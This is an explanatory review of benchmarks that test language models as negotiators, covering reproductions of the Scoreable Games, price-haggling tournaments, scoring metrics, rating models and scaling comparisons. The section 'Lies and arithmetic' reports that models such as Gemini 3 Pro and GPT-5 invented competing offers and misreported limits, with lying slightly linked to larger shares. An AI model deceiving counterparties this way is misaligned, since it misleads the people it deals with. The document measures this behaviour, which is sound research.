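Two teams at the University of Amsterdam have repeated the Scoreable Games with other models, and both found problems with the test itself. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, used open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The game requires each model to mark its private plan, public answer and proposed deal with separate tags, and many of the models with fewer than ten billion parameters struggled to do this. The smallest model, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, got the tags wrong so often that the program could not read a deal in 60% of its games. Missing tags also caused the program to send a model's private plans to the other parties. This happened in about 46% of the answers from the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and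 in none from the one with 32 billion. A larger model can therefore do better in this game because it formats its answers correctly.

García and colleagues then removed the negotiation by having GPT-4o mini, as the developer, propose a final deal without hearing from the other parties. It found an acceptable deal in nine of ten games, compared with eight of ten when six copies negotiated. The secret scores are easy to guess. One party is called the Environmental League, and the background text says that other cities want compensation, so the developer can work out a compromise from the rules alone. The other parties also cannot hold out for more, because the program votes for them and accepts any final deal that gives them their minimum. García and colleagues suggest that the game mainly measures whether a model can infer a compromise and follow the format. Ten games per condition are too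 few to show that negotiating makes no difference, but a model can score highly without it.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, found that reaching an acceptable deal doesn't require a language model. In their simple procedure, each party in turn takes the current deal and changes one issue after another in its own favour, in random order, until the deal meets its minimum. This produced an acceptable deal 63% of the time in the original game and between 68% and 83% in three variants. GPT-4o mini managed 55% in the original and between 15% and 55% in the variants.

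The same team checked whether the test compares models fairly and found that their ranking depends on the game. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of the original games and GPT-4o mini in 55%. In one variant, Mistral-Small never succeeded, while GPT-4o mini stayed at 55%. Each figure comes from 20 games, so differences of 10 or 20 points could be chance, but Mistral-Small's fall from 80% to zero is too large to be.

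The prompt also affected the results. Abdelnabi and colleagues guided the models through reasoning steps, such as working out what the others want, and chose the combination of steps by testing GPT models. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four steps. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters stayed between 80% and 95%. The gap between the two models was 85 percentage points with one combination and 30 with another. Using one prompt for every model therefore means that the choice of prompt partly determines the measured gap between them.

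The games are also less varied than they look. All five are about construction projects, as were ten more that the team generated with the original instructions. A model that did well in all of them might not do well at selling a used car.

### One sale from opening to close

Bergemann and colleagues returned to a sale between two parties and made the offers unambiguous by having models act through tools, which are commands that a program carries out. One command makes an offer, another accepts or rejects the current offer, and others send a message, look up past prices, wait for a reply or quit. A model can write anything in a message, but only the offer command makes an offer. The other side can't see the model's reasoning. The seller names the first price, and the talks last at most ten rounds.

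Each model knows its own reservation price and can look up the item's highest and lowest past prices. It also receives expert advice on bargaining, such as to open aggressively and to make smaller concessions as the talks go on. The test therefore measures how well a model bargains with this advice, and the model may bargain differently without it.

In an example from the paper, the item is a used laptop with past prices between $800 and $1,500. The buyer will pay up to $1,200 and the seller needs at least $900, so there is $300 to divide. The seller opens at $1,400. The buyer replies that this is too much for a used laptop and offers $950. The seller says it cannot go that low and offers $1,150. The buyer could accept this and gain $50, a sixth of the $300. Instead it offers $1,050, the seller accepts, and each side gains $150.

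Because the program records every offer, it can also measure how the parties got there. The seller's opening price was 1,400/900, or about 1.56 times its reservation price. Its next offer gave up half of the margin it still had:

(1,400 − 1,150) / (1,400 − 900) = 0.50

The buyer's second offer gave up 40% of its own remaining margin:

(1,050 − 950) / (1,200 − 950) = 0.40

A second example uses the same laptop, but now the buyer will pay at most $850 and the seller needs at least $1,100. The seller asks for $1,300 and the buyer offers $800. The seller then says it can't go below $1,100, the buyer says it can't go above $850, and the buyer quits. Both statements are true here, but hagglers often lie about their limits. The program doesn't have to interpret the statements because neither is a formal offer. Both sides gain nothing, which is the best they could have done.

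### Fifteen thousand negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues used this environment both to train small models and to run a tournament between five leading models of 2025. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 items, making 15,000 negotiations in total. The table gives averages for the 400 items on which a profitable deal was possible, and the shares of the surplus count only completed deals.

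| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller | Seller's opening price, as a multiple of its reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 2.07 |
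| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% | 2.14 |

As a seller, o3 asked for about three times its reservation price, while the others asked for about twice theirs, yet it closed the most deals and took the largest share. It managed both by starting high and conceding quickly. At its average rates, an o3 seller with a reservation price of $100 opens at $304 and gives up 55% of its margin in the first round. That brings its price down to about $192, close to the $197 at which DeepSeek-V3 would open with the same reservation price.

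A seller could also take a large share by conceding slowly. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 72.6% as a seller after an ordinary opening, giving up about 43% of its remaining margin per round. But it closed the fewest deals of any seller.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer. It gave up 67% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other buyer, and its negotiations were the shortest. It also closed the fewest deals, although conceding so readily should at least have produced more of them. Bergemann and colleagues describe it as cautious from the start, but its opening bids averaged 37% below the seller's asking price, in the middle of the other buyers' range of 34% to 40%. Its later moves probably explain more of its result.

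These are correlations across five models. Nobody made the same model open higher or concede more slowly, so the tournament can't show how much either habit affects results. Bergemann and colleagues infer that bargaining performance depends on strategy and is not an inherent property of scale. The models did use different strategies, but the tournament never varied size while holding the rest constant, so scale could still influence which strategy a model uses.

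Bergemann and colleagues also divided the items into five price bands. As a buyer, o3 took between 44% and 50% of the surplus in every band, while Flash took 17% in the cheapest band and 30% in the most expensive. They treat such consistency as a mark of a strong bargainer, but the evidence for that is mixed. DeepSeek-V3 took a far smaller share than o3 as a buyer, yet its share varied across the bands by almost the same amount (6.4 points, compared with 6.1 for o3). Among the sellers, GPT-4.1 was slightly more consistent than o3.

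Sellers took about 63% of the surplus on average, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to sellers naming the first price. But the seller also went first in NegotiationArena's sale, where most pairs of models settled below the midpoint, favoring the buyer. The price history may have helped sellers in the newer test. Bergemann and colleagues always set the seller's reservation price at least 10% below the lowest past price, so a buyer who judges fairness by past prices will tend to offer too much.

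The other 200 items, for which no profitable deal existed, revealed a weakness that the rest of the tournament would have missed. Buyers hardly ever paid more than their limit, but some sellers sold at a loss, almost always to o3. GPT-4.1 made 23 such sales to o3, or 11.5% of the 200, and none to the other four buyers. Flash made 19, all to o3. Without o3 in the tournament, neither would have made a losing sale. DeepSeek-V3 took the smallest share of any seller when a deal was possible, yet made only one losing sale to o3. Even within one simple game, the sellers ranked differently on keeping to a limit than on winning a large share.

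### Why self-play cannot show who bargains better

A model that plays both roles against itself averages 50% however well it bargains, because the two parties' shares always add up to 100%. In such games, o3 took 32.3% as buyer and 67.7% as seller, while DeepSeek-V3 took 48.5% and 51.5%. When the two models played each other, o3 took 61.8% as buyer and 77.5% as seller, an average of about 70%, and a tester could not have predicted that it would win from either model's games against itself.

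Self-play can show whether two copies of a model reach agreement and, in games with several issues, how much value they create together. Davidson and colleagues used it mainly for those purposes, but they warn that even these results may not carry over to other opponents. A cooperative model may do well with its copy but lose to a model that exploits it, and a model that does badly against itself may still beat weaker ones. Self-play can also hide how a model affects other models. When o3 bought from itself, the seller never accepted a loss, so those games didn't reveal that GPT-4.1 and Flash would sell to o3 at a loss.

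## How deals are turned into scores and rankings

To rank models by their negotiations, someone must first decide what to count. Suppose two AI buyers, Easy and Tough, each try to buy the desk from the same five sellers. Four sellers have the limits used earlier, so delivery next week creates $55 of surplus and delivery tomorrow creates $40. The fifth has a high offer from a dealer and needs at least $120 for delivery tomorrow or $100 for next week. The buyer can pay at most $100 for tomorrow or $95 for next week, so no deal can suit both sides.

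Easy agrees to everything. It pays each of the first four sellers $75 for delivery next week and gains $20 each time, then pays the fifth $105 and loses $10. Tough insists on $62 with delivery tomorrow. The first three sellers accept, and Tough gains $38 each time. The fourth refuses, and Tough walks away from the fifth. All the measures below except irrational acceptances use only the four cases in which a deal was possible.

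| Measure | Formula | Easy | Tough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | Deals closed / deals possible | 4/4 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Value created | Surplus of the deals / largest possible surplus | 220/220 = 100% | 120/220 = 55% |
| Value claimed | Buyer's gain / surplus of the deals | 80/220 = 36% | 114/120 = 95% |
| Surplus efficiency | Buyer's gain / largest possible surplus | 80/220 = 36% | 114/220 = 52% |
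| Irrational acceptances | Deals worse than walking away / all negotiations | 1/5 = 20% | 0/5 = 0% |
| Share of benchmark | Buyer's gain / gain of an ideal buyer | 80/160 = 50% | 114/160 = 71% |

Easy ranks first on deal rate and value created, and Tough ranks first on everything else. A platform that wants buyers and sellers to leave satisfied might prefer Easy, while a customer who only wants a cheap desk should prefer Tough. Value claimed makes Tough look better than it is, because it does not count the sale Tough lost or the surplus it wasted by insisting on delivery tomorrow. Surplus efficiency counts both losses.

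### The gap to an ideal bargainer

The last row assumes that an ideal buyer would have gained $40 from each of the four sellers. Researchers have calculated such benchmarks in different ways, and the results mean different things.

If the opponent is a program with known rules, a researcher can compute the best strategy against it. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for haggling over a single price. The strategy is Bayesian. It starts with probabilities for the opponent's hidden limit, urgency and attitude, and updates them after every offer. It is the best strategy only against that program, and a person might respond to it differently.

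If both sides are strategic, a researcher can use an equilibrium instead. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain contracts, uses a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side does the best it can given its beliefs and the other side's strategy, and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability. In the study's game, rational parties who can both gain from a deal should agree within two rounds, so the study measures how long agents take and how much of the surplus remains after the delay. If each extra round reduced the value by 5%, a $55 surplus would be worth 55 × 0.95⁴, or about $45, when the parties agreed in round five. But equilibrium play may not be the most profitable against an opponent who departs from it, as a language model may.

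The strictest benchmark is calculated as if everyone's preferences were known. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which three players trade coloured chips over nine turns. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has private values for the other colours. The researchers calculated the largest total gain that would leave nobody worse off, then ran the same games with 216 people, two language models and a Bayesian bargaining program. In the simplest version, the Bayesian program reached 74% of the maximum. Players with private information can't generally be expected to find every worthwhile trade, so a score well below 100% is not a sign of incompetence.

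GPT-4o earned about as much as the people in these games, and Gemini 1.5 Pro earned less. People tended to propose swaps of roughly equal numbers of chips, while both models often offered more chips than they asked for, up to five for one, and few of their offers were rejected. The Bayesian program asked for more than it gave, and its offers were often rejected, yet it earned the most. Players with equal scores can therefore bargain differently, in ways that would matter against a tougher opponent.

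### When nearly every negotiation ends in a deal

Deal rate separates models that can complete a negotiation from those that can't, but it barely distinguishes models that nearly always agree when they should. In TERMS-Bench, 13 language models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no acceptable price. A fixed program set the opponent's prices and decisions, and a language model only put them into words. Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the possible deals.

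| Bargainer | Deal rate | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| Program that concedes 30% per offer | 99.9% | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 |

Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the highest deal rate of the twelve models but the second-lowest surplus. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the lowest deal rate but the second-highest surplus. The program that gives up 30% of its remaining margin with every offer doesn't understand language, but it matched Doubao's deal rate because anyone who keeps conceding will eventually reach a price the other side accepts.

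When price is the only issue, surplus efficiency is the deal rate multiplied by the average share of the surplus in completed deals. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.699 of the surplus per completed deal, and Doubao averaged 0.523. Closing every deal would have raised Claude's score only from 0.694 to 0.699. The rate of irrational acceptances no longer separates these models much either, since only Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus accepted any impossible deals, and it accepted about one in 600.

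Because the opponent is known, researchers can also examine why a model falls short. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini the opponent's actual limit, urgency and attitude, 98% of its gap to the ideal strategy remained. The same information closed Claude Opus 4.7's gap completely. GPT-4o-mini apparently could not use the information, while Claude had fallen short mostly because it lacked it. Accurate guesses about the opponent did not guarantee a good score. xAI's Grok 4.20 made the most accurate guesses but had only a middling surplus.

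Every model faces the same program, so later models' scores can be compared with earlier ones', as the release claim requires. But a model that scores well may be good only at beating this program. When the researchers replaced the invented prices with ones based on Amazon products, the rankings of eleven models correlated at 0.90 with the originals. That suggests the results don't depend on the particular prices, but the opponent still followed the same rules. Both versions also involve only price, so neither measures value created.

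### Scores based on what people prefer

Money is not the only thing a buyer may care about. A buyer who wanted a particular camera and came home with a cheap drone has saved money and failed. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, introduce AgoraBench, a test with nine kinds of market, including monopolies and sellers with a bad reputation. Their buyer score, MERIT, has three parts:

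Consumer surplus = (limit − price) / (limit − seller's cost)

Negotiation power = (opening price − price) / (opening price − seller's cost)

Acquisition ratio = similarity between the items wanted and the items bought

Software calculates the similarity from the items' descriptions. To weight the parts of the score, the team showed 180 people pairs of negotiations and asked which was better. The fitted weights were 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10. Given one negotiation that people preferred and one that they didn't, the combined score ranks the preferred one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 68% for profit alone.

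Suppose a seller whose cost is $60 opens at $120, and a buyer with a limit of $100 gets the desk for $75. Consumer surplus is 25/40, or 0.63, negotiation power is 45/60, or 0.75, and the acquisition ratio is 1, for a total of about 2.38. If the seller had opened at $180 and the final price had still been $75, negotiation power would be 0.88 and the total 2.51. The buyer would score higher for the same desk at the same price, only because the seller started higher.

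On this test, models also ranked differently by deal rate than by quality. Among five older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest deal rate, 88.5%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average MERIT score, 80.3%.

### From results to ratings

When models negotiate with each other, a model's average share depends on which opponents it faced. A rating model is meant to correct for this by estimating each participant's skill from all the results.

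The Elo system, which comes from chess, updates ratings after each match. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and A's new rating is R_A + K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K controls the size of the update. With equal ratings and K set to 32, a win adds 16 points. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over the years. A language model tested in a single week doesn't change, yet its final Elo rating still depends on the order in which a computer processed the matches.

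The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by fitting all the matches together. It gives each participant a skill θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. Only differences in skill matter, so a researcher can set any one participant's skill to zero. If every model improved by the same amount, the ratings would not move at all. The model also treats every win alike, and a negotiator who takes 51% of the surplus gets the same credit as one who takes 95%.

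For PieArena, Zhu and colleagues adapted Bradley-Terry to shares. They use the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A's expected share is

μ = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γx + φ)

Here γ is the effect of speaking first, x is +1 if A speaks first and −1 if B does, and φ is the advantage of A's role in that scenario. If A's skill is 0.5 higher than B's, and neither role nor speaking order matters, the expected share is

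1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.62

A should therefore take 62% of the surplus on average, or about $25 of the $40 in the desk sale. Individual deals will vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/(1 + κ)), where κ is a precision estimated separately for each scenario. With PieArena's estimates, the standard deviation is about 13 percentage points for haggling over a contractor's price and about 27 for a job offer with many terms, so a single job negotiation is very weak evidence of which language model is better.

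The Beta model's predictions of the actual share were off by an average of 14 percentage points on results not used for fitting, compared with 17 for Elo. Much of the improvement came from accounting for roles and speaking order. When two equally skilled models negotiate in the contractor scenario, one role is expected to get about 62% of the surplus. By comparison, the highest-rated model in the pool is expected to get about 64% against the lowest-rated one when neither has a positional advantage.

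### What a single rating hides

Suppose A takes 60% of the surplus from B, B takes 60% from C, and C takes 60% from A. This could happen if B believes A's bluffs about other offers, C is too impatient to outlast B, and C ignores A's bluffs. A researcher who saw only the first two results would estimate a skill difference of 0.41 in each pairing and predict that A takes 69% from C, but A takes 40%. With equal numbers of matches in all three pairings, the best fit gives everyone the same rating and predicts an even split every time, although every pairing splits 60/40.

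The ratings would also depend on which other models took part. If the researcher added several models that bargain like B, A's rating would rise above C's, even though A still loses to C. Publishing the results for each pairing would address this, provided there are enough matches to make them reliable. PieArena has twelve negotiations per pair in each scenario. That is enough for an overall ranking, but in the job scenario the result for a single pairing is uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points either way.

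A rating that combines several scenarios can also hide reversals. In PieArena's price haggling, GPT-5 ranked first of 13 models and Claude Opus 4.5 eleventh. In the two scenarios with several issues, Claude ranked first and GPT-5 fourth. Based on these ratings, GPT-5 should take about 69% of the surplus when it haggles with Claude over price, but only 46% when they negotiate over several terms. GPT-5's advantage on price is clear, while Claude's lead on several terms is small and uncertain. The combined ranking puts GPT-5 first and Claude eighth, which would be a poor guide for someone choosing an agent to negotiate a job offer.

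### PieArena's models and students

PieArena began with 326 chat models, of which 232 responded reliably enough to test. Zhu and colleagues then had each model negotiate with itself over a property sale in which the buyer's and seller's demands were incompatible, and kept only the 149 that walked away in all six attempts. Of those, 20 completed six job-offer negotiations without mismatched terms, broken rules or irrational acceptances. The team then removed near-duplicates and impractical models and added new releases, which brought the total to 13.

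The screening makes the remaining comparisons cleaner, but it also removed most of the models that negotiate badly, and correlations usually shrink when a group loses its weakest members. Even if bargaining and mathematics correlate only modestly among these 13 models, they could correlate strongly among all 326.

The final data contain more than 25,000 transcripts of models negotiating, plus 167 sessions involving students from negotiation courses at an American business school. In one job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of students negotiated with each other, and each model negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times. The team repeated the model games with a scaffold that has the model take two private steps before each message, one to record the offers so far and what the other side seems to want, and one to plan its next move.

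| Pair | Value created, no scaffold | Deals out of 20 | Value created, scaffold | Deals out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 19 | 0.970 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 19 | 0.941 | 18 |
| Students | 0.874 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 19 | 0.962 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 19 | 0.903 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 20 | 0.860 | 12 |

Without the scaffold, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created significantly more value than the students, and six models created significantly less. GPT-5.2's lead over the students could be due to chance. With the scaffold, six models improved significantly, and none was significantly worse than the students. The largest gains went to models that had started low. Models like GPT-5 were already within a few points of the maximum, so their small gains don't show that planning help is useless to strong models. Recording the state of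 the talks helped three of the twelve models on its own, compared with six for the full scaffold, so it accounts for only part of the benefit.

These averages include only completed deals, so they don't reflect how often negotiations fail. Gemini 2.5 Flash created more value per deal with the scaffold but completed 12 deals instead of 20. Across all 13 models, the average with the scaffold rises from 86% to 92% of the possible value if we ignore failures, but falls from 79% to 78% if we count each failure as zero. Some failures may be mistakes in filling out the final terms rather than in bargaining, but the parties would have no valid contract either way. The scaffold seems to produce better but fewer deals, so whether it helps depends on how harmful a failed negotiation is.

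GPT-5 also negotiated with the students. In a property sale where only the price was negotiable, it took 60.3% of a $200,000 surplus on average over 68 completed deals. It beat the students significantly both with and without the scaffold, but it was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may come from the role. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8% and GPT-5 46.2% over 40 deals, a difference small enough to be chance. These students had just been coached on this type of negotiation, they alternated roles, and GPT-5 always used its scaffold, so we can't attribute their better result to the extra issues alone. Neither exercise compared GPT-5 with experienced professionals, although earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found trained students about as good.

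### Lies and arithmetic

PieArena also counts false statements of fact, such as an invented competing offer or a misreported limit. GPT-5 judges the statements and can see both sides' private instructions. The lie rate is the number of lies per message, so it could exceed 1. Without the scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, compared with 34 for GPT-5.2, 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23 for GPT-5 and 11 for Grok 4. The rates depend heavily on what is being negotiated. OpenAI's o4-mini told 6 lies per 100 messages in negotiations with several issues and 47 when price was the only issue, while Gemini 3 Pro lied more when there were several issues.

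The individual figures are rough. GPT-5's counts correlated at 0.76 with those of two human annotators, but agreement among eight possible AI judges was low. The ranking of the models was more stable, and barely changed when Zhu and colleagues removed judgments where the judge and the model came from the same company.

Lying more than the other side was associated with a slightly larger share, 1.9 percentage points for each one-standard-deviation increase in the difference. The analysis can't show that the lies caused the gain, because a model may lie more when it is bargaining harder anyway. If lying does increase a model's share, post-training that makes the model more honest could lower its bargaining score without reducing its ability.

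The models also had to calculate what the final deal was worth to them, which allows a small test of whether models that are better at arithmetic also bargain better. GPT-5.2 was right every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12% of the time, yet their overall ratings were almost identical. In the published figures for the 13 models, this accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.54 with value created in self-play, but only about 0.22 with the overall rating against other models. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The gap between them is at least consistent with arithmetic helping a model find a good package of terms more than it helps the model win a larger share.

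## Whether larger and newer models bargain better

PieArena's 13 models differ in size, release date and maker, so their ranking can't show which of these factors makes a model bargain better. Other researchers have held more of these factors constant, but nobody has yet varied size alone.

### Six sizes of one model

The cleanest comparison comes from Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Their models haggled over real cars, houses and electronic devices. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The main measure is the discount the buyer obtains:

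discount = (retail price − final price) / retail price

A good buyer gets a large discount and a good seller gives a small one.

To test the effect of size, the researchers used six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The six bargained with each other, and each also bargained with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study. In both experiments, the larger Qwen models got larger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers.

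The games against DeepSeek-R1 are the better evidence because the opponent stays the same. Zhu, Sun and colleagues give figures for two of the sizes, based on 39 cases in which every pairing of models reached a deal. Buying from DeepSeek-R1, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 3.1% off and the 14-billion one got 5.1%. DeepSeek-R1 got 6.1% from a copy of itself, so doubling the size closed about two-thirds of the gap. As sellers, the two Qwen models gave DeepSeek-R1 discounts of 13.1% and 11.3%, compared with the 6.1% it got from its copy, so doubling the size closed only about a quarter of that gap.

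These results support the claim that larger models bargain better for one model family and one kind of haggling, but part of the gain may come from fewer blunders. In the main tournament, the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded its budget in 11.8% of negotiations as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. The 14-billion-parameter model did so in 4.8% and 2.1%. Selling below cost means giving a very large discount, so a model can improve its score just by correctly checking the price against its cost. The smallest models may do badly for an even simpler reason, such as losing track of the conversation.

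### The same size, one generation later

Price was the only issue in those games, so they measured only value claimed. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu, includes a second ladder in a game that also measures value created. A manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit and a shop sells it for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides agree on a quantity, which determines the surplus, and a total payment, which divides it. By the paper's formulas, an order of 60 units creates about 83% of the possible surplus when demand is high and 62% when it is low, whatever the shop pays.

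In the table, each model plays both roles in 240 negotiations. The third column shows how often at least one side agreed to lose money.

| Model | Value created | Irrational acceptances | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 89.8% | 20.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 94.1% | 5.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 96.1% | 1.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-Max, size undisclosed | 98.7% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

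Within Qwen3, larger models create more value and accept irrational deals less often. The step from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters is fairly weak evidence, because bad deals fell only from about 13 to 4, a difference close to the limit of what chance could produce. The improvement with Qwen3-Max is clearer, but Alibaba has not disclosed that model's size and may have trained it differently. Liang and Xu therefore treat the result as evidence about one model family, not as a general scaling law.

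The first two rows compare two model generations with the same number of parameters. Irrational acceptances fall by about 73% from the older to the newer, similar to the 69% fall in the later step, where size more than doubles from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters. This supports the release claim. Scale could still have contributed, because the newer model may have had more training data. Qwen3 models can also reason before they answer, unlike Qwen2.5-14B.

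Each model bargained with itself, so a larger share for the buyer in the last column could mean that the larger Qwen models are better buyers or, equally, that they are weaker sellers.

### Stronger and weaker models from one company

Several studies compare two models from the same company. Companies rarely disclose the sizes of their commercial models, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about the effect of size than tests on a series of models of known sizes, but they remove many differences between companies.

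In Project Deal, Anthropic randomly assigned people stronger or weaker models to bargain for them. Claude first interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents based on Claude then traded for them on Slack, with no human intervention possible. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees exchanged their belongings only according to the deals in one of the all-Opus markets, so the sales used to compare Opus with Haiku were simulated.

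Anthropic compared each person's results with the two models, which removes the effect of owning more desirable things. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku (p = 0.001), a large difference given that participants in the market that counted averaged 5.4 deals each. Among 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05.

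Individual sales suggest that opening prices contributed to the difference. Haiku offered a lab-grown ruby for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked $60 for the same ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. In the earlier tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 also opened with high prices and won a large share of the surplus.

Some of the extra deals may be sales that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made, so they do not show that Opus created more value in total. Anthropic could check this by comparing the total surplus in the mixed and Opus-only markets, using the limits people gave in their interviews. Anthropic also tested its own models on volunteers from its staff, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its more expensive model gets better deals. A replication by outsiders, with models from several companies, would be more convincing.

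The participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. A company that chose a negotiating agent by user satisfaction could miss a price difference of more than 10%.

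Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller and slightly older GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model, GPT-5.2, claimed more than GPT-5-mini in both roles when the two bargained, taking 52.3% as a buyer and 64.8% as a seller, an average of about 59%. As a seller, it also held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did.

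The table also shows why an upgrade can help one customer without helping customers in general. Suppose both sides start with GPT-5-mini. If only the buyer upgrades to GPT-5.2, the buyer's share rises from 41.9% to 52.3%. If the seller then upgrades too, the buyer's share falls to 37.9%, below where it started. Two GPT-5.2 agents create more value than two GPT-5-mini agents, 98.2% of the maximum instead of 94.0%, but the buyer still gets less of the possible surplus, about 37% instead of 39%.

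*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) tests a third pair, using the sale from NegotiationArena. A price above 50 units, the midpoint between the two sides' limits, counts as a win for the seller, and a price below 50 counts as a win for the buyer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro won 60% of its games as a seller and 63% as a buyer. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lighter model of the same generation, won 5% as a seller and 42% as a buyer. Flash's average price as a seller was 40.07, almost exactly its cost of 40.

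The gap between Pro and Flash is much wider when they sell than when they buy, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues found the same asymmetry. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points. A study that tests models only as buyers may therefore underestimate how much they differ. In Project Deal, however, Opus gained about equally in both roles.

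### Nine models in three tiers

Liang and Xu's main experiment covers a flagship, a middle-tier model and an older baseline model from each of three companies. Their study has 9,840 negotiations, but the comparison of tiers uses only 2,160, in which each model bargained with itself. The flagships created 98.9% of the possible value on average, compared with 91.0% for the baseline models. Irrational acceptances fell from 19.2% among the baseline models to 0.6% in the middle tier and 0.0% among the flagships.

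| Company | Flagship | Middle tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 98.2% | GPT-5-mini: 94.0% | GPT-4o-mini: 84.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 99.8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 99.1% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 98.7% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 98.7% | Qwen3-32B: 96.1% | Qwen2.5-14B: 89.8% |

Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, account for the low baseline average and most of the irrational acceptances. Their irrational acceptance rates were 36.2% and 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's baseline model, created as much value as Alibaba's flagship and more than OpenAI's. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the two oldest models in the study and the only ones that do not reason before answering. The tiers therefore combine differences in size, age and reasoning, and the sharpest contrast is between models with and without reasoning.

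GPT-4o-mini's rate is surprising because the same model was the most careful buyer in the other study. In the haggling over cars and houses, it exceeded its budget in only 0.4% of negotiations, the lowest rate of the nine models. In the supply game, it agreed to lose money as a buyer in 33.9%. The tasks require different calculations. A buyer with a budget only has to compare two numbers, whereas the shop has to work out what an order will probably earn:

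expected profit = 60 × expected sales − payment

Expected sales depend on the size of the order and on uncertain demand. Of the 138 loss-making agreements that Liang and Xu classified, 109 involved a buyer who overestimated revenue. GPT-4o-mini may therefore be willing to refuse a bad deal but unable to recognise one when the arithmetic is harder. If so, improving its mathematics would directly raise its bargaining score in the supply game but have little effect in the simpler game.

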